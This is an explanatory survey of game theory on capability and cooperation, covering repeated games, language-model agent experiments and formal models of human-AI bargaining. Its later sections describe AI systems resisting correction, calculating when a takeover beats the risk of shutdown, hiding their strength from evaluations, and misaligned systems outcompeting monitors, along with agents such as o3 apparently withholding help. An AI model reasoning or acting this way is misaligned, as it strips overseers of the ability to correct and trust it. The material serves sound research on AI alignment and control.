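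Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, study games in which two players with two actions each play once, see the outcome and play again, possibly for different payoffs. Such a game has sixteen possible endings, so sixteen numbers describe each player's payoffs. The games that satisfy quasisupermodularity and single crossing have measure zero, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of satisfying them. The two conditions require each player to be indifferent between its actions in two of the four second-stage games.

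These turn out to be the games that follow a first round in which one player took the higher action and the other the lower. Suppose player 1 has cooperated and player 2 has defected, and consider what player 1 does next:

- If player 2 had cooperated in the first round, this history would never have arisen, and player 1's plan for it would have made no difference to its payoff. By single crossing, cooperating at this history can't be strictly better than defecting. If it were, it would also have to be strictly better against the more cooperative partner.
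- If player 1 had defected in the first round, its plan for this history would again have made no difference, so planning to cooperate would have cost nothing. By quasisupermodularity, it must also cost nothing when player 1 does cooperate in the first round.

Player 1 must therefore be indifferent. A similar argument covers the history in which only player 1 defected. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players would punish or forgive after these histories. In the final round, however, a player strictly prefers to defect after all of them, so the standard conditions fail.

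Feng and Sabarwal also study a weaker requirement, that best replies rise with the other player's strategy, whether or not the payoffs satisfy the standard conditions. The set of games that meet it has infinite measure, and their subgame-perfect equilibria still form a complete lattice. (Infinite measure doesn't mean that most games qualify. The games in which one particular payoff exceeds a million also have infinite measure.)

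In one example, two firms first choose between an old and a new technology and then between low and high output. If its rival keeps the old technology, a firm gets at least 17 in total by keeping it too and at most 16 by switching. If its rival switches, the firm gets at least 14 by keeping the old technology and at most 13 by switching. Each firm therefore keeps the old technology whatever its rival plans to do later.

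Feng and Sabarwal prove that this independence is general. If a player's best replies rise and no two endings give the same payoff, its best first action depends only on its partner's first action, not on the partner's plans for the second round. Even this larger class of games therefore excludes the promises and threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated dilemma, so the effect of capability in such a dilemma has to be worked out with calculations like those for the discount threshold.

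### When limits on complexity help

The discount threshold assumes that the players never know which round is the last. If they do know, defection in the final round can't be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, shows that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to constant defection, so the result doesn't depend on subgame perfection.

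Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) accounts for cooperation by limiting the complexity of players' strategies, while still assuming that players maximise their own payoffs. An *automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, carries out each strategy. Its current state determines its action, and that state together with the other player's action determines its next state. Constant defection takes one state and grim trigger takes two.

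Counting rounds takes many more states. To cooperate for 99 rounds with a cooperative partner and defect in the hundredth, a machine needs 100 states, because if it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat what it did from there. So if the limit on both players' machines is anywhere from 2 to 99 states, grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium of the hundred-round game with the original payoffs. A player could first defect in round 99 at the latest, and would then get 5 + 1 over the last two rounds, no more than the 3 + 3 from cooperating.

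The 1985 result also covers machines large enough to count to the end. Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states that for any whole number k, if the number of rounds n is large enough and both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one, in which the players' average payoffs are within 1/k of R. One way to construct such an equilibrium is to make the players remember a long sequence of earlier moves, which leaves them too few states to count down to the end.

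This no longer works if both players' machines have enough states. Neyman shows that, for some constant c, machines with at least e^(cn) states restore the equilibria of the unrestricted n-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection. Greater capability can therefore destroy cooperation even when the players' goals haven't changed. But the required number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and Neyman proves in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) that limiting just one of the two machines is enough to keep the cooperative equilibria. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the folk theorems.

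A large enough gap in complexity can also let one player predict the other. In repeated matching pennies, a machine exponentially larger than its opponent can eventually win every round, because it can work out the cycle the smaller machine must fall into. A machine with a smaller advantage gains almost nothing in the long run. Being predictable is less dangerous in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can always secure P by defecting.

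### Reasoning ability in human groups

People do cooperate in games with a known last round, as they did in Potters and Suetens's 30-round experiments with complements and substitutes. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether people who reason better also cooperate more. They sorted students into groups by their scores on a reasoning test. The students didn't know how the groups had been formed, and each played a series of repeated games with changing partners from the same group.

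In the working-paper version, the prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, with a 75 per cent chance of another round. High-scoring and low-scoring groups started out cooperating at similar rates, but cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. In mixed sessions, cooperation also increased over time, and players with higher scores cooperated more.

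The higher scorers weren't simply more inclined to cooperate. When the chance of another round (δ) was 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one high-scoring session. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.08 and risk-dominant if δ exceeds 0.39. Both criteria were met at 50 per cent, yet most groups failed to cooperate, so neither reliably predicts what people do.

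Proto and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower-scoring players more often defected right after a round in which both had cooperated, giving up future cooperation for an immediate gain of 2 points. Higher scorers were, if anything, more likely to defect in response to a defection. These small differences added up over many rounds. If this explanation is right, there should be no gap where defecting brings no immediate gain. In a repeated stag hunt, both groups did soon cooperate and continued throughout.

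In these experiments, ability helped players carry out an equilibrium that was already available. In Neyman's games, there is no cooperative equilibrium unless the complexity of the players' strategies is limited. The two results are therefore compatible, and the effect of better reasoning may depend on whether the players know when their interaction will end.

Cooperation may also depend on what players know about each other. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. A player's ability can thus affect cooperation by changing what their partner expects of them, even if the payoffs are the same.

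### Memory length in language-model agents

Memory length is a capability of a language-model agent that an experimenter can vary without changing the model. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied it for seven open models in four games. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They were told this chance and asked to maximise their long-term rewards. They could see the moves from between 0 and 80 past rounds.

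Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there was a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the *traveller's dilemma*, in which each player names a claim and has an incentive to undercut the other slightly. With no memory, cooperation was mostly low, as one would expect if players can't respond to the past. A record of just one round brought every model to at least 99 per cent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Longer records often had the opposite effect. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices with 2 rounds of memory and then with 80:

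| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
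| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as declining with memory and the other 10 as staying at 95 per cent or more. Their figures support nine of those ten. The exception appears to be Qwen in the trust game, which fell to 90 per cent at ten rounds of memory before recovering. The declines range from 3 percentage points for Mistral to 86 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the trust game. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some of those runs differed widely.

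A longer memory doesn't take away any strategies, since an agent can ignore the older rounds. The theory of repeated games therefore gives no reason for cooperation to become unsustainable. The agents changed how they used the record. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the text can't have been the main cause of the decline. Defections stay visible for longer in a long record, and agents that respond to them can end up in something like the permanent punishment that follows a false alarm.

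Explicit reasoning often made this worse. With 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7 per cent of its choices in the trust game when it reasoned before choosing, and in all of them when it gave only its decision. This was the largest difference for any model. In some cases reasoning helped. In the public goods game, Gemma earned 1.00 per round without reasoning, the payoff if nobody contributes, and 1.26 with reasoning.

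Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rate then rose to at least 96 per cent in all four games, including the three it hadn't been trained on. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the choice made, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate as well as making it more capable of thinking ahead.

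The closest test of a rise in *one* player's capability paired agents with memories of different lengths. In the trust game, copies of Llama-4-Scout with 2 rounds of memory played copies with 80 rounds. The agents with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often than their partners, and these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs with two short-memory agents.

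## Bargaining when the stronger side needs the weaker less

Players who gain from working together must divide the gains. Bargaining theory predicts the division from each side's *disagreement point*, what that side would get if the talks failed. In John Nash's 1950 solution, the two sides reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. A later version gives extra weight to the gain of the side with more *bargaining power*, which may come from patience or being able to act faster.

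A side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if talks fail, can be worse than what it had before the two sides met. Suppose two sides can produce 10 together, and that the weaker had 4 and the stronger 3 before they met. If failed talks returned them to that position, agreement would gain them 3 in total. With equal bargaining power, the weaker side would get half of that gain on top of its 4, for a total of 5.5. But suppose the stronger side could seize much of what the weaker side owns, so that failed talks would leave the stronger with 5 and the weaker with 1. Agreement would then gain them 4 in total, and the weaker side would accept 3 because it would otherwise have 1. They would avoid a fight and waste nothing, but the weaker side would have less than the 4 it had before they met.

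In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies this to the common hope that humans and advanced AI systems will need each other and so stay on good terms. In biology, a *mutualism* is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. Bargaining doesn't guarantee mutualism, because it guarantees each side only its disagreement point.

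### What an AI would give in exchange

Mohseni treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another, and assumes only that the AI acts as if it had goals. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability θ is the amount it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources. However, it is fully productive only if humans get at least x̄, the share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If humans get less, it produces only a fraction ω of what it otherwise would. This fraction is the AI's independence, which is 0 if the AI can do nothing without humans and 1 if it doesn't need them.

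The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff was about 0.632. AI raises their productivity, so they can reach the same payoff with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If human productivity is 5, humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

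Now suppose the AI doesn't care about humans and that failed talks cost it nothing beyond the loss of their help.

- If humans get at least x̄, the AI produces θ(1 − x). Alone, it would keep all the resources and produce ωθ. It therefore gains from an agreement only if x is below 1 − ω.
- If humans get less than x̄, the AI gives up resources and still goes without their help, so it does no better than it would alone.
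- Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h.

A share that leaves both sides better off therefore exists exactly when

ω < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

With x̄ = 0.05 and x_h = 0.2, independence must be below 0.8.

Capability doesn't appear in this condition because θ multiplies both what the AI produces with humans and what it produces alone. Suppose humans get a share of 0.3 and ω is 0.5. At θ = 1 the AI keeps 0.7 by cooperating and produces 0.5 alone, and at θ = 100 these become 70 and 50. Its gain from cooperating has grown a hundredfold, and it stays positive however large θ gets. But if ω rises to 0.75, the AI would produce 75 alone at θ = 100, so it would refuse to give humans a share of 0.3. As in the earlier choice between a joint project and its alternative, the AI's choice depends on whether its alternative improves faster than cooperation does.

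### The agreement the two sides reach

The condition shows only that an agreement *could* leave humans better off. The agreement they actually get also depends on bargaining power and on what they would lose if talks failed. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to a case in which human productivity is 5, x̄ is 0.05 and humans would lose half of their earlier payoff if talks failed. Bargaining power runs from 0 to 1. The entries are human payoffs, which compare with 0.63 before AI:

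| AI's independence (ω) | AI's bargaining power 0.5 | AI's bargaining power 0.9 | AI's bargaining power close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Even if the AI depends completely on humans, they end up worse off than before once the AI has most of the bargaining power. It then gives them only enough to keep them working or what they would get if talks failed, whichever is more. These figures are the same at every θ, because multiplying the AI's gain by a constant doesn't change which agreement has the largest Nash product.

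Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to such a share in only 36.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges used, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

The pattern in the table holds whenever the two sides reach an agreement and settle ties in favour of the larger human share. Under these conditions, the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent or gains bargaining power, or when humans stand to lose more from failed talks. Mohseni calls this result the monotonicity theorem.

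The proof uses a single-crossing argument that compares the agreed human share with a larger one. The larger share is better for humans, so it can't also be better for the AI, or the two sides would have chosen it. If both shares are above x̄, the AI's gain falls by the same amount at each as it becomes more independent. That is a bigger proportional loss at the larger share, where its gain was already smaller. For example, human shares of 0.2 and 0.3 give the AI gains of 0.8 and 0.7 per unit of capability at ω = 0, but 0.3 and 0.2 at ω = 0.5. Moving to the larger share therefore reduces the AI's gain by an eighth at ω = 0 and by a third at ω = 0.5, so the product of the two sides' gains shifts in favour of the smaller share.

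### Costs that humans can impose

Humans may also have leverage because they can do damage if talks fail. Let g be the output the AI would lose, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The largest share it would concede to humans then rises from 1 − ω to 1 − ω + g, provided that share is at least x̄. A fully independent AI would concede up to g. With x_h = 0.2, humans would need the ability to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output to stay above their earlier welfare.

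The AI's capability, θ, matters when the loss humans can inflict is fixed. Suppose that loss is one unit of output. This is all of the AI's potential output at θ = 1, a tenth at θ = 10 and a hundredth at θ = 100. If the AI is fully independent, the threat stops being sufficient at θ = 5.

Mohseni assumes that g falls in this way as capability grows. That is plausible if humans can do only a fixed amount of damage, but less plausible if they can, for example, switch off a third of the AI's data centres, because the loss would then grow with the AI's output and θ would cancel again. Either way, a relationship that rests on threats alone isn't a mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans.

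### How much alignment is needed

If humans can neither supply anything the AI needs nor harm it enough, they depend on it caring about them. Mohseni represents how much the AI cares by a weight α between 0 and 1, called *alignment*. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its goal output plus α times the human payoff.

At full independence, giving humans the share x_h costs the AI θx_h of goal output and gives humans a payoff of 0.632. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α)θx_h. Giving humans even more doesn't make the exchange more attractive, because each further unit adds less to their payoff. Required alignment is therefore at least

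θx_h/(θx_h + 0.632),

whatever the bargaining power. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is θ/(θ + v), where v is what a small extra amount of resources adds to the human payoff, per unit, at x_h. With a human productivity of 5, v is about 1.84.

| Capability (θ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
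|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Capability no longer cancels out, because the AI now weighs its own output, which θ multiplies, against something θ doesn't multiply. An AI with α = 0.9 and nearly all the bargaining power keeps humans above their earlier welfare until θ reaches about 17. Beyond that, it gives them too little to keep them above that level, even though its goals haven't changed. No bargain can keep them above it once θ exceeds about 28.

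The values of α mean little by themselves because they depend on the units used to measure goal output. If those units were ten times as large, θ = 10 would become θ = 1 and the minimum α would fall from 0.76 to 0.24, though the AI would behave the same way. Mohseni accepts this and relies only on the claim that required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, which is true in any fixed units.

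That claim needs a further premise, that the AI's goals are *insatiable*, meaning that as its capability grows, the value to the AI of another unit of resources rises without limit relative to its value to humans. The usual argument, that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, supports only part of this premise, because a goal can always benefit from more resources without the benefit per unit growing. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with a goal whose value doesn't grow with capability, none of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent before. The condition for exchange didn't change.

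#### Whether alignment would last

Alignment must also survive competition among AI systems. An aligned system gives some of its resources to humans, so a misaligned one has more left to grow with. Mohseni shows that if systems grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread unless the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share that aligned systems give away. Suppose aligned systems give humans 20 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and remove 30 per cent of the resources of those they catch. The expected penalty is then 15 per cent, which is less than the 20 per cent that aligned systems give away, so misaligned systems take over.

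The problem is worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Suppose the monitors would catch 80 per cent of misaligned systems if all the monitors were aligned, and each system caught loses half its resources. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below half of the population, but take over if they start above it, because too few of the monitors are aligned. All this assumes that systems which keep more resources spread faster. Developers who choose which systems to copy could prevent that, and Mohseni counts such choices as penalties.

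### Will a more capable AI need humans less?

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that the AI's independence grows with its capability, along with its bargaining power and what humans would lose from failed talks. Two developments would end the AI's dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for humans might keep appearing. If ω never rose above 0.7 and human productivity were 5, both sides could still gain from an exchange however capable the AI became.

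Mohseni illustrates the argument with a path on which all these quantities rise together and human productivity stays at 3. An agreement that benefits both sides exists until ω passes two-thirds. But the AI's growing bargaining power pushes humans below their earlier welfare much sooner, when ω is only about 0.34. The timing depends on the chosen path, but the example shows how humans could lose out while the AI still depended heavily on them.

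Some partners have disappeared or declined once they were no longer needed. Mohseni mentions the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondrion (the part of a cell that usually supplies energy) after acquiring a pathway that made it unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Other weak partners, such as domesticated animals, have survived because the stronger partner controls their reproduction, but this is not the kind of relationship that people who hope for mutualism have in mind.

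#### Comparative advantage

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that the total amount of AI is limited, so it may make sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to humans. Most people may then still have well-paid jobs.

In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that ω is below 1. But humans need 1 − ω, the share of the AI's output that their work accounts for, to exceed x_h, the share of resources they need. If their work accounts for only 5 per cent of the output, the AI will give them at most 5 per cent of the resources, even if they need 20 per cent. The standard argument for trade assumes that people who don't trade keep what they own, so it doesn't cover a case in which the other side can outbid humans for land and energy. Smith himself makes an exception for a world in which it would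 be profitable to starve humans and use the energy for more computing.

Competition among AI systems for human help would raise the human share to at most 1 − ω, while competition among humans would lower it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, would do much better. In a calculated example, an elite of 5 per cent of the population needs no alignment from the AI until ω reaches about 0.92, while the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 at ω = 0.5. The gap at ω = 0.5 arises because the example assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose.

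#### Humans may be cheap to satisfy

A strong reply to the claim about near-perfect alignment is that economic growth might make human needs a tiny part of what an AI could produce. If human productivity rose in proportion to capability, from 5 to 50 to 500 as θ went from 1 to 10 to 100, the last column of the alignment table would stay at 0.35. Mohseni concedes this, but doubts that technology can keep shrinking the amount of land, food and energy people need.

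Growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans, but this is a weaker reply if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. Once such an AI is fully independent and faces no threat from humans, it has no reason to give them even 0.2 per cent of the resources, and growth doesn't by itself create one.

#### Less reason to harm

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AI agents legal freedoms so that those with their own goals have less reason to deceive people to become independent. Mohseni credits Barnett with the point that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If the AI can get everything it wants without affecting what humans have, humans are no worse off when talks fail.

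Mohseni agrees. Exchange would still have ended, but humans wouldn't be worse off for it. The disagreement is about whether a very capable AI would want the resources that humans use. An AI with insatiable goals would want them, but one with modest goals might not.

Even a modestly capable AI could take something that humans value. Suppose humans also want to be able to correct the AI, and no gain in consumption would make up for losing that ability completely. The AI has a reason to resist correction, which could stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose too that humans care equally about consumption and control, and that the AI values its goal at 1 at most. In the worst case, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power must have an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept a 10 per cent chance of correction, and at least 0.64 to accept a 90 per cent chance. More effective oversight therefore requires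 more alignment, but the required alignment doesn't keep rising as the AI becomes more capable.

### Contracts and law

Institutions might also protect humans whatever the AI's values are. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages, as corporations already do. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period. If the gains from continuing to trade are much larger than the gains from war, peace is an equilibrium.

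The discount threshold for repeated games shows how this depends on independence. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives humans a share x in every round in return for their help. If it breaks the agreement, it keeps everything for one round while the help is still in place, and then works alone for good. It gets θ(1 − x) per round by trading, θ in the round when it cheats, and ωθ afterwards. Trading is at least as good if

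δ ≥ x/(1 − ω),

where δ is the weight on the next round. Capability cancels once more. With x = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 at ω = 0, 0.4 at ω = 0.5 and 0.8 at ω = 0.75. From ω = 0.8 upwards, no amount of patience short of δ = 1 sustains the agreement. This is the same limit as in the exchange condition, so contract rights help most while the AI still needs a good deal from humans.

Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems because those may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Laws could still protect humans if somebody enforced them against such a system. But the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the system itself, and Mohseni argues that either one raises the question of alignment again.

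In the final version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) name two traits that make serious conflict possible: goals that clash with human goals, and *strategic reasoning*, the ability to predict others' decisions and plan around them. An AI needs this ability to foresee that humans might shut it down, and an AI that has it might copy itself elsewhere first. Strategic reasoning can therefore turn an existing difference in goals into conflict. Salib and Goldstein add that the clashing goals needn't result from failed alignment, because two rival groups of people could each successfully align an AI with their own narrow interests.

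### Agreements that the future will undo

An agreement that suits both sides today may not last if one of them is about to become much stronger. Mohseni studies this in a two-period model. After the first period, humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep the current agreement. If they don't, the two sides bargain again, this time with the AI in a stronger position.

Suppose human productivity is 5 and the disagreement payoff is the same as before. In the first period, θ = 1, ω = 0.5 and bargaining power is equal, so humans get 0.70 and the AI gets 0.76. In the second period, θ = 10, ω = 0.9 and the AI's bargaining power is 0.9, so humans would get 0.32 and the AI 9.2. Humans therefore halt development. Both sides would do better with a human share of 0.25 in the second period, which would give humans 0.71 and the AI 7.5. If the AI could commit to that share beforehand, humans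 would let development continue. Without a binding commitment, it would offer them a share of only about 0.08 in the second period.

Mohseni proves that when the AI can commit in this way, humans halt only if no later agreement would be better for both sides. Like other ways of giving up options, the commitment must be credible, and it must hold even if the AI later outthinks whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up such commitments while humans still have leverage.

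Partial alignment doesn't always help. In another of Mohseni's examples, humans sometimes halted even though both sides could have gained by continuing. This happened in 65 per cent of the cases with α = 0, in 86 per cent with α = 0.8, and in none with α at 0.998 or above. A moderately aligned AI gives humans a better agreement in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

#### Confrontation

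An AI might also act first. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares two policies for an AI that earns one unit of reward per step. If it stays under human control, humans shut it down with probability p in each step. If it takes over, it pays a cost C once, earns nothing else in that step, and is safe from then on. Taking over is better if

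C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the AI would take over if doing so meant giving up less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With δ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, the limit is 3.74 steps' worth. If taking over means giving up no reward, the AI prefers to take over whenever δ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for a 1 per cent chance of shutdown.

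Patience therefore has the opposite of its effect in repeated games, because a successful takeover rules out punishment and a patient AI values that safety more.

The result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing after the first step. With δ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 1, the AI would then need at least a 52 per cent chance of success before it preferred a takeover. Greater capability could raise that chance or lower the cost, and so make a cooperative AI confrontational even if its goals stayed the same.

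Saklakov represents alignment as a very high cost of confrontation and concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by confronting. Otherwise, either the AI attacks or humans, expecting this, shut it down first. But the formula treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, although humans could bargain over it. If C is 10 and δ is 0.99, lowering that chance from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent per step would make cooperation the better policy for the AI. Such a bargain would depend on whether the AI could believe a promise to leave it running.

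### Why capable parties might still fight

Goldstein observes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that war destroys things both sides could have shared. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources. Each side then expects to get 40 per cent of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. They fight only if something prevents them from agreeing on such a division or from trusting each other to keep to it.

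Disagreement about who would win can prevent a bargain. If each side puts its own chances at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein argues that such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Benchmark scores don't show how likely each side is to win, the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and they may analyse the same evidence differently. Humans may also be overconfident, and each side has an incentive to bluff.

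Mohseni argues that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, provided that it loses little by hiding its strength and often goes undetected. The model also assumes that highly capable systems aren't too common. Under these conditions, aligned and misaligned systems both hide, so evaluations fail to show which systems are capable, and catching a system hiding doesn't show that it is misaligned.

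Shifts in power can also cause war even if both sides know everything. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance from the next round onwards, with eleven rounds in all. If war destroys 20 per cent of the resources in every round and the winner keeps the rest, fighting now is worth 4.4 to humans. If they wait, the AI will never need to give them more than 0.28 per round, so even if it gave them everything in the first round, they would get at most 3.8 in total. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, unless the AI can make a binding promise of better terms later.

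Goldstein expects large and sudden shifts in power, because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains new abilities abruptly, and may come to improve itself. Some compromises would also shift power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

Goldstein limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power. If a far stronger AI were certain to win a war that would destroy 2 per cent of the resources, the two sides could still agree on peace, but humans would get at most 2 per cent. Peace would be easy to reach but worth very little to humans, which is the outcome that concerns Mohseni.

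In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether sufficiently capable AI systems would find ways to avoid conflict that harms them all. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) Some capabilities would help a great deal. Two systems might let each other inspect copies of themselves, which would reduce uncertainty about their strength and intentions. They might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

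But Clifton points out that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or design successors. A system that spent time making itself more transparent might also fall behind its rivals. And some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify what they have disclosed.

Better commitment can even make conflict more likely. Suppose two sides must each commit to demanding 40 or 60 per cent of the resources before learning the other's demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Demanding 60 is worthwhile for a side that thinks the other has at least a two-thirds chance of demanding 40. If both think so, both demand 60 and end up in conflict. Making the commitments more credible doesn't solve this, because each side is already bound when it discovers the mistake, and it may encourage both sides to make more threats. Clifton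 suggests commitments with a built-in fallback, under which incompatible demands lead to another bargaining procedure instead of a fight.

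## Whether language-model agents fit the assumptions

Experiments can test whether a given kind of player satisfies the assumptions of the theorems about capability, but they can't refute the theorems themselves, which are proved. The player must keep the same goals as it becomes more capable, a single number must describe its capability, and it must choose the best reply to its payoffs. A player that chooses the best reply should act the same way when the same payoffs are written in different units.

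Language-model agents are hard to check against these assumptions because an experimenter can't set their payoffs directly. The experimenter can only describe a game in a prompt and ask the model to choose, and the model's choice depends on its training.

### Instructions to help when helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut test whether agents adopt a goal given to them in words. Ten copies of one model work alongside each other for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four out of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. In every round, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory lists who holds what, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. A finished task earns a notional $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the instructions tell every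 agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request truthfully and submits at once completes about 204 tasks, which counts as perfect play. The table gives the output of eight models from 2025 as a percentage of perfect play, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Normal play | Software makes the requests | Software sends the replies |
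|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues measured general capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These scores were almost uncorrelated with output (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). But eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

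Agents may also produce little because they are unwilling to share, or because they forget to ask for what they need or to submit what they have finished. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange. If software makes all the right requests, the agents still decide whether to answer, so a shortfall suggests unwillingness. If software answers every request, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a shortfall suggests incompetence. With automated replies, o3 reached 94.9 per cent of perfect play, so it knew how to do the work. With automated requests, it reached only 15.2 per cent, which suggests it was unwilling to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash's problem appeared to be incompetence rather than unwillingness.

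The separation isn't perfect, because automating requests cut o3-mini's output from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent when it should only have made the work easier. Agents still submitted their own tasks in this condition, and o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could have completed, compared with 95 per cent in normal play. It also answered about three-quarters of the requests. Unwillingness alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

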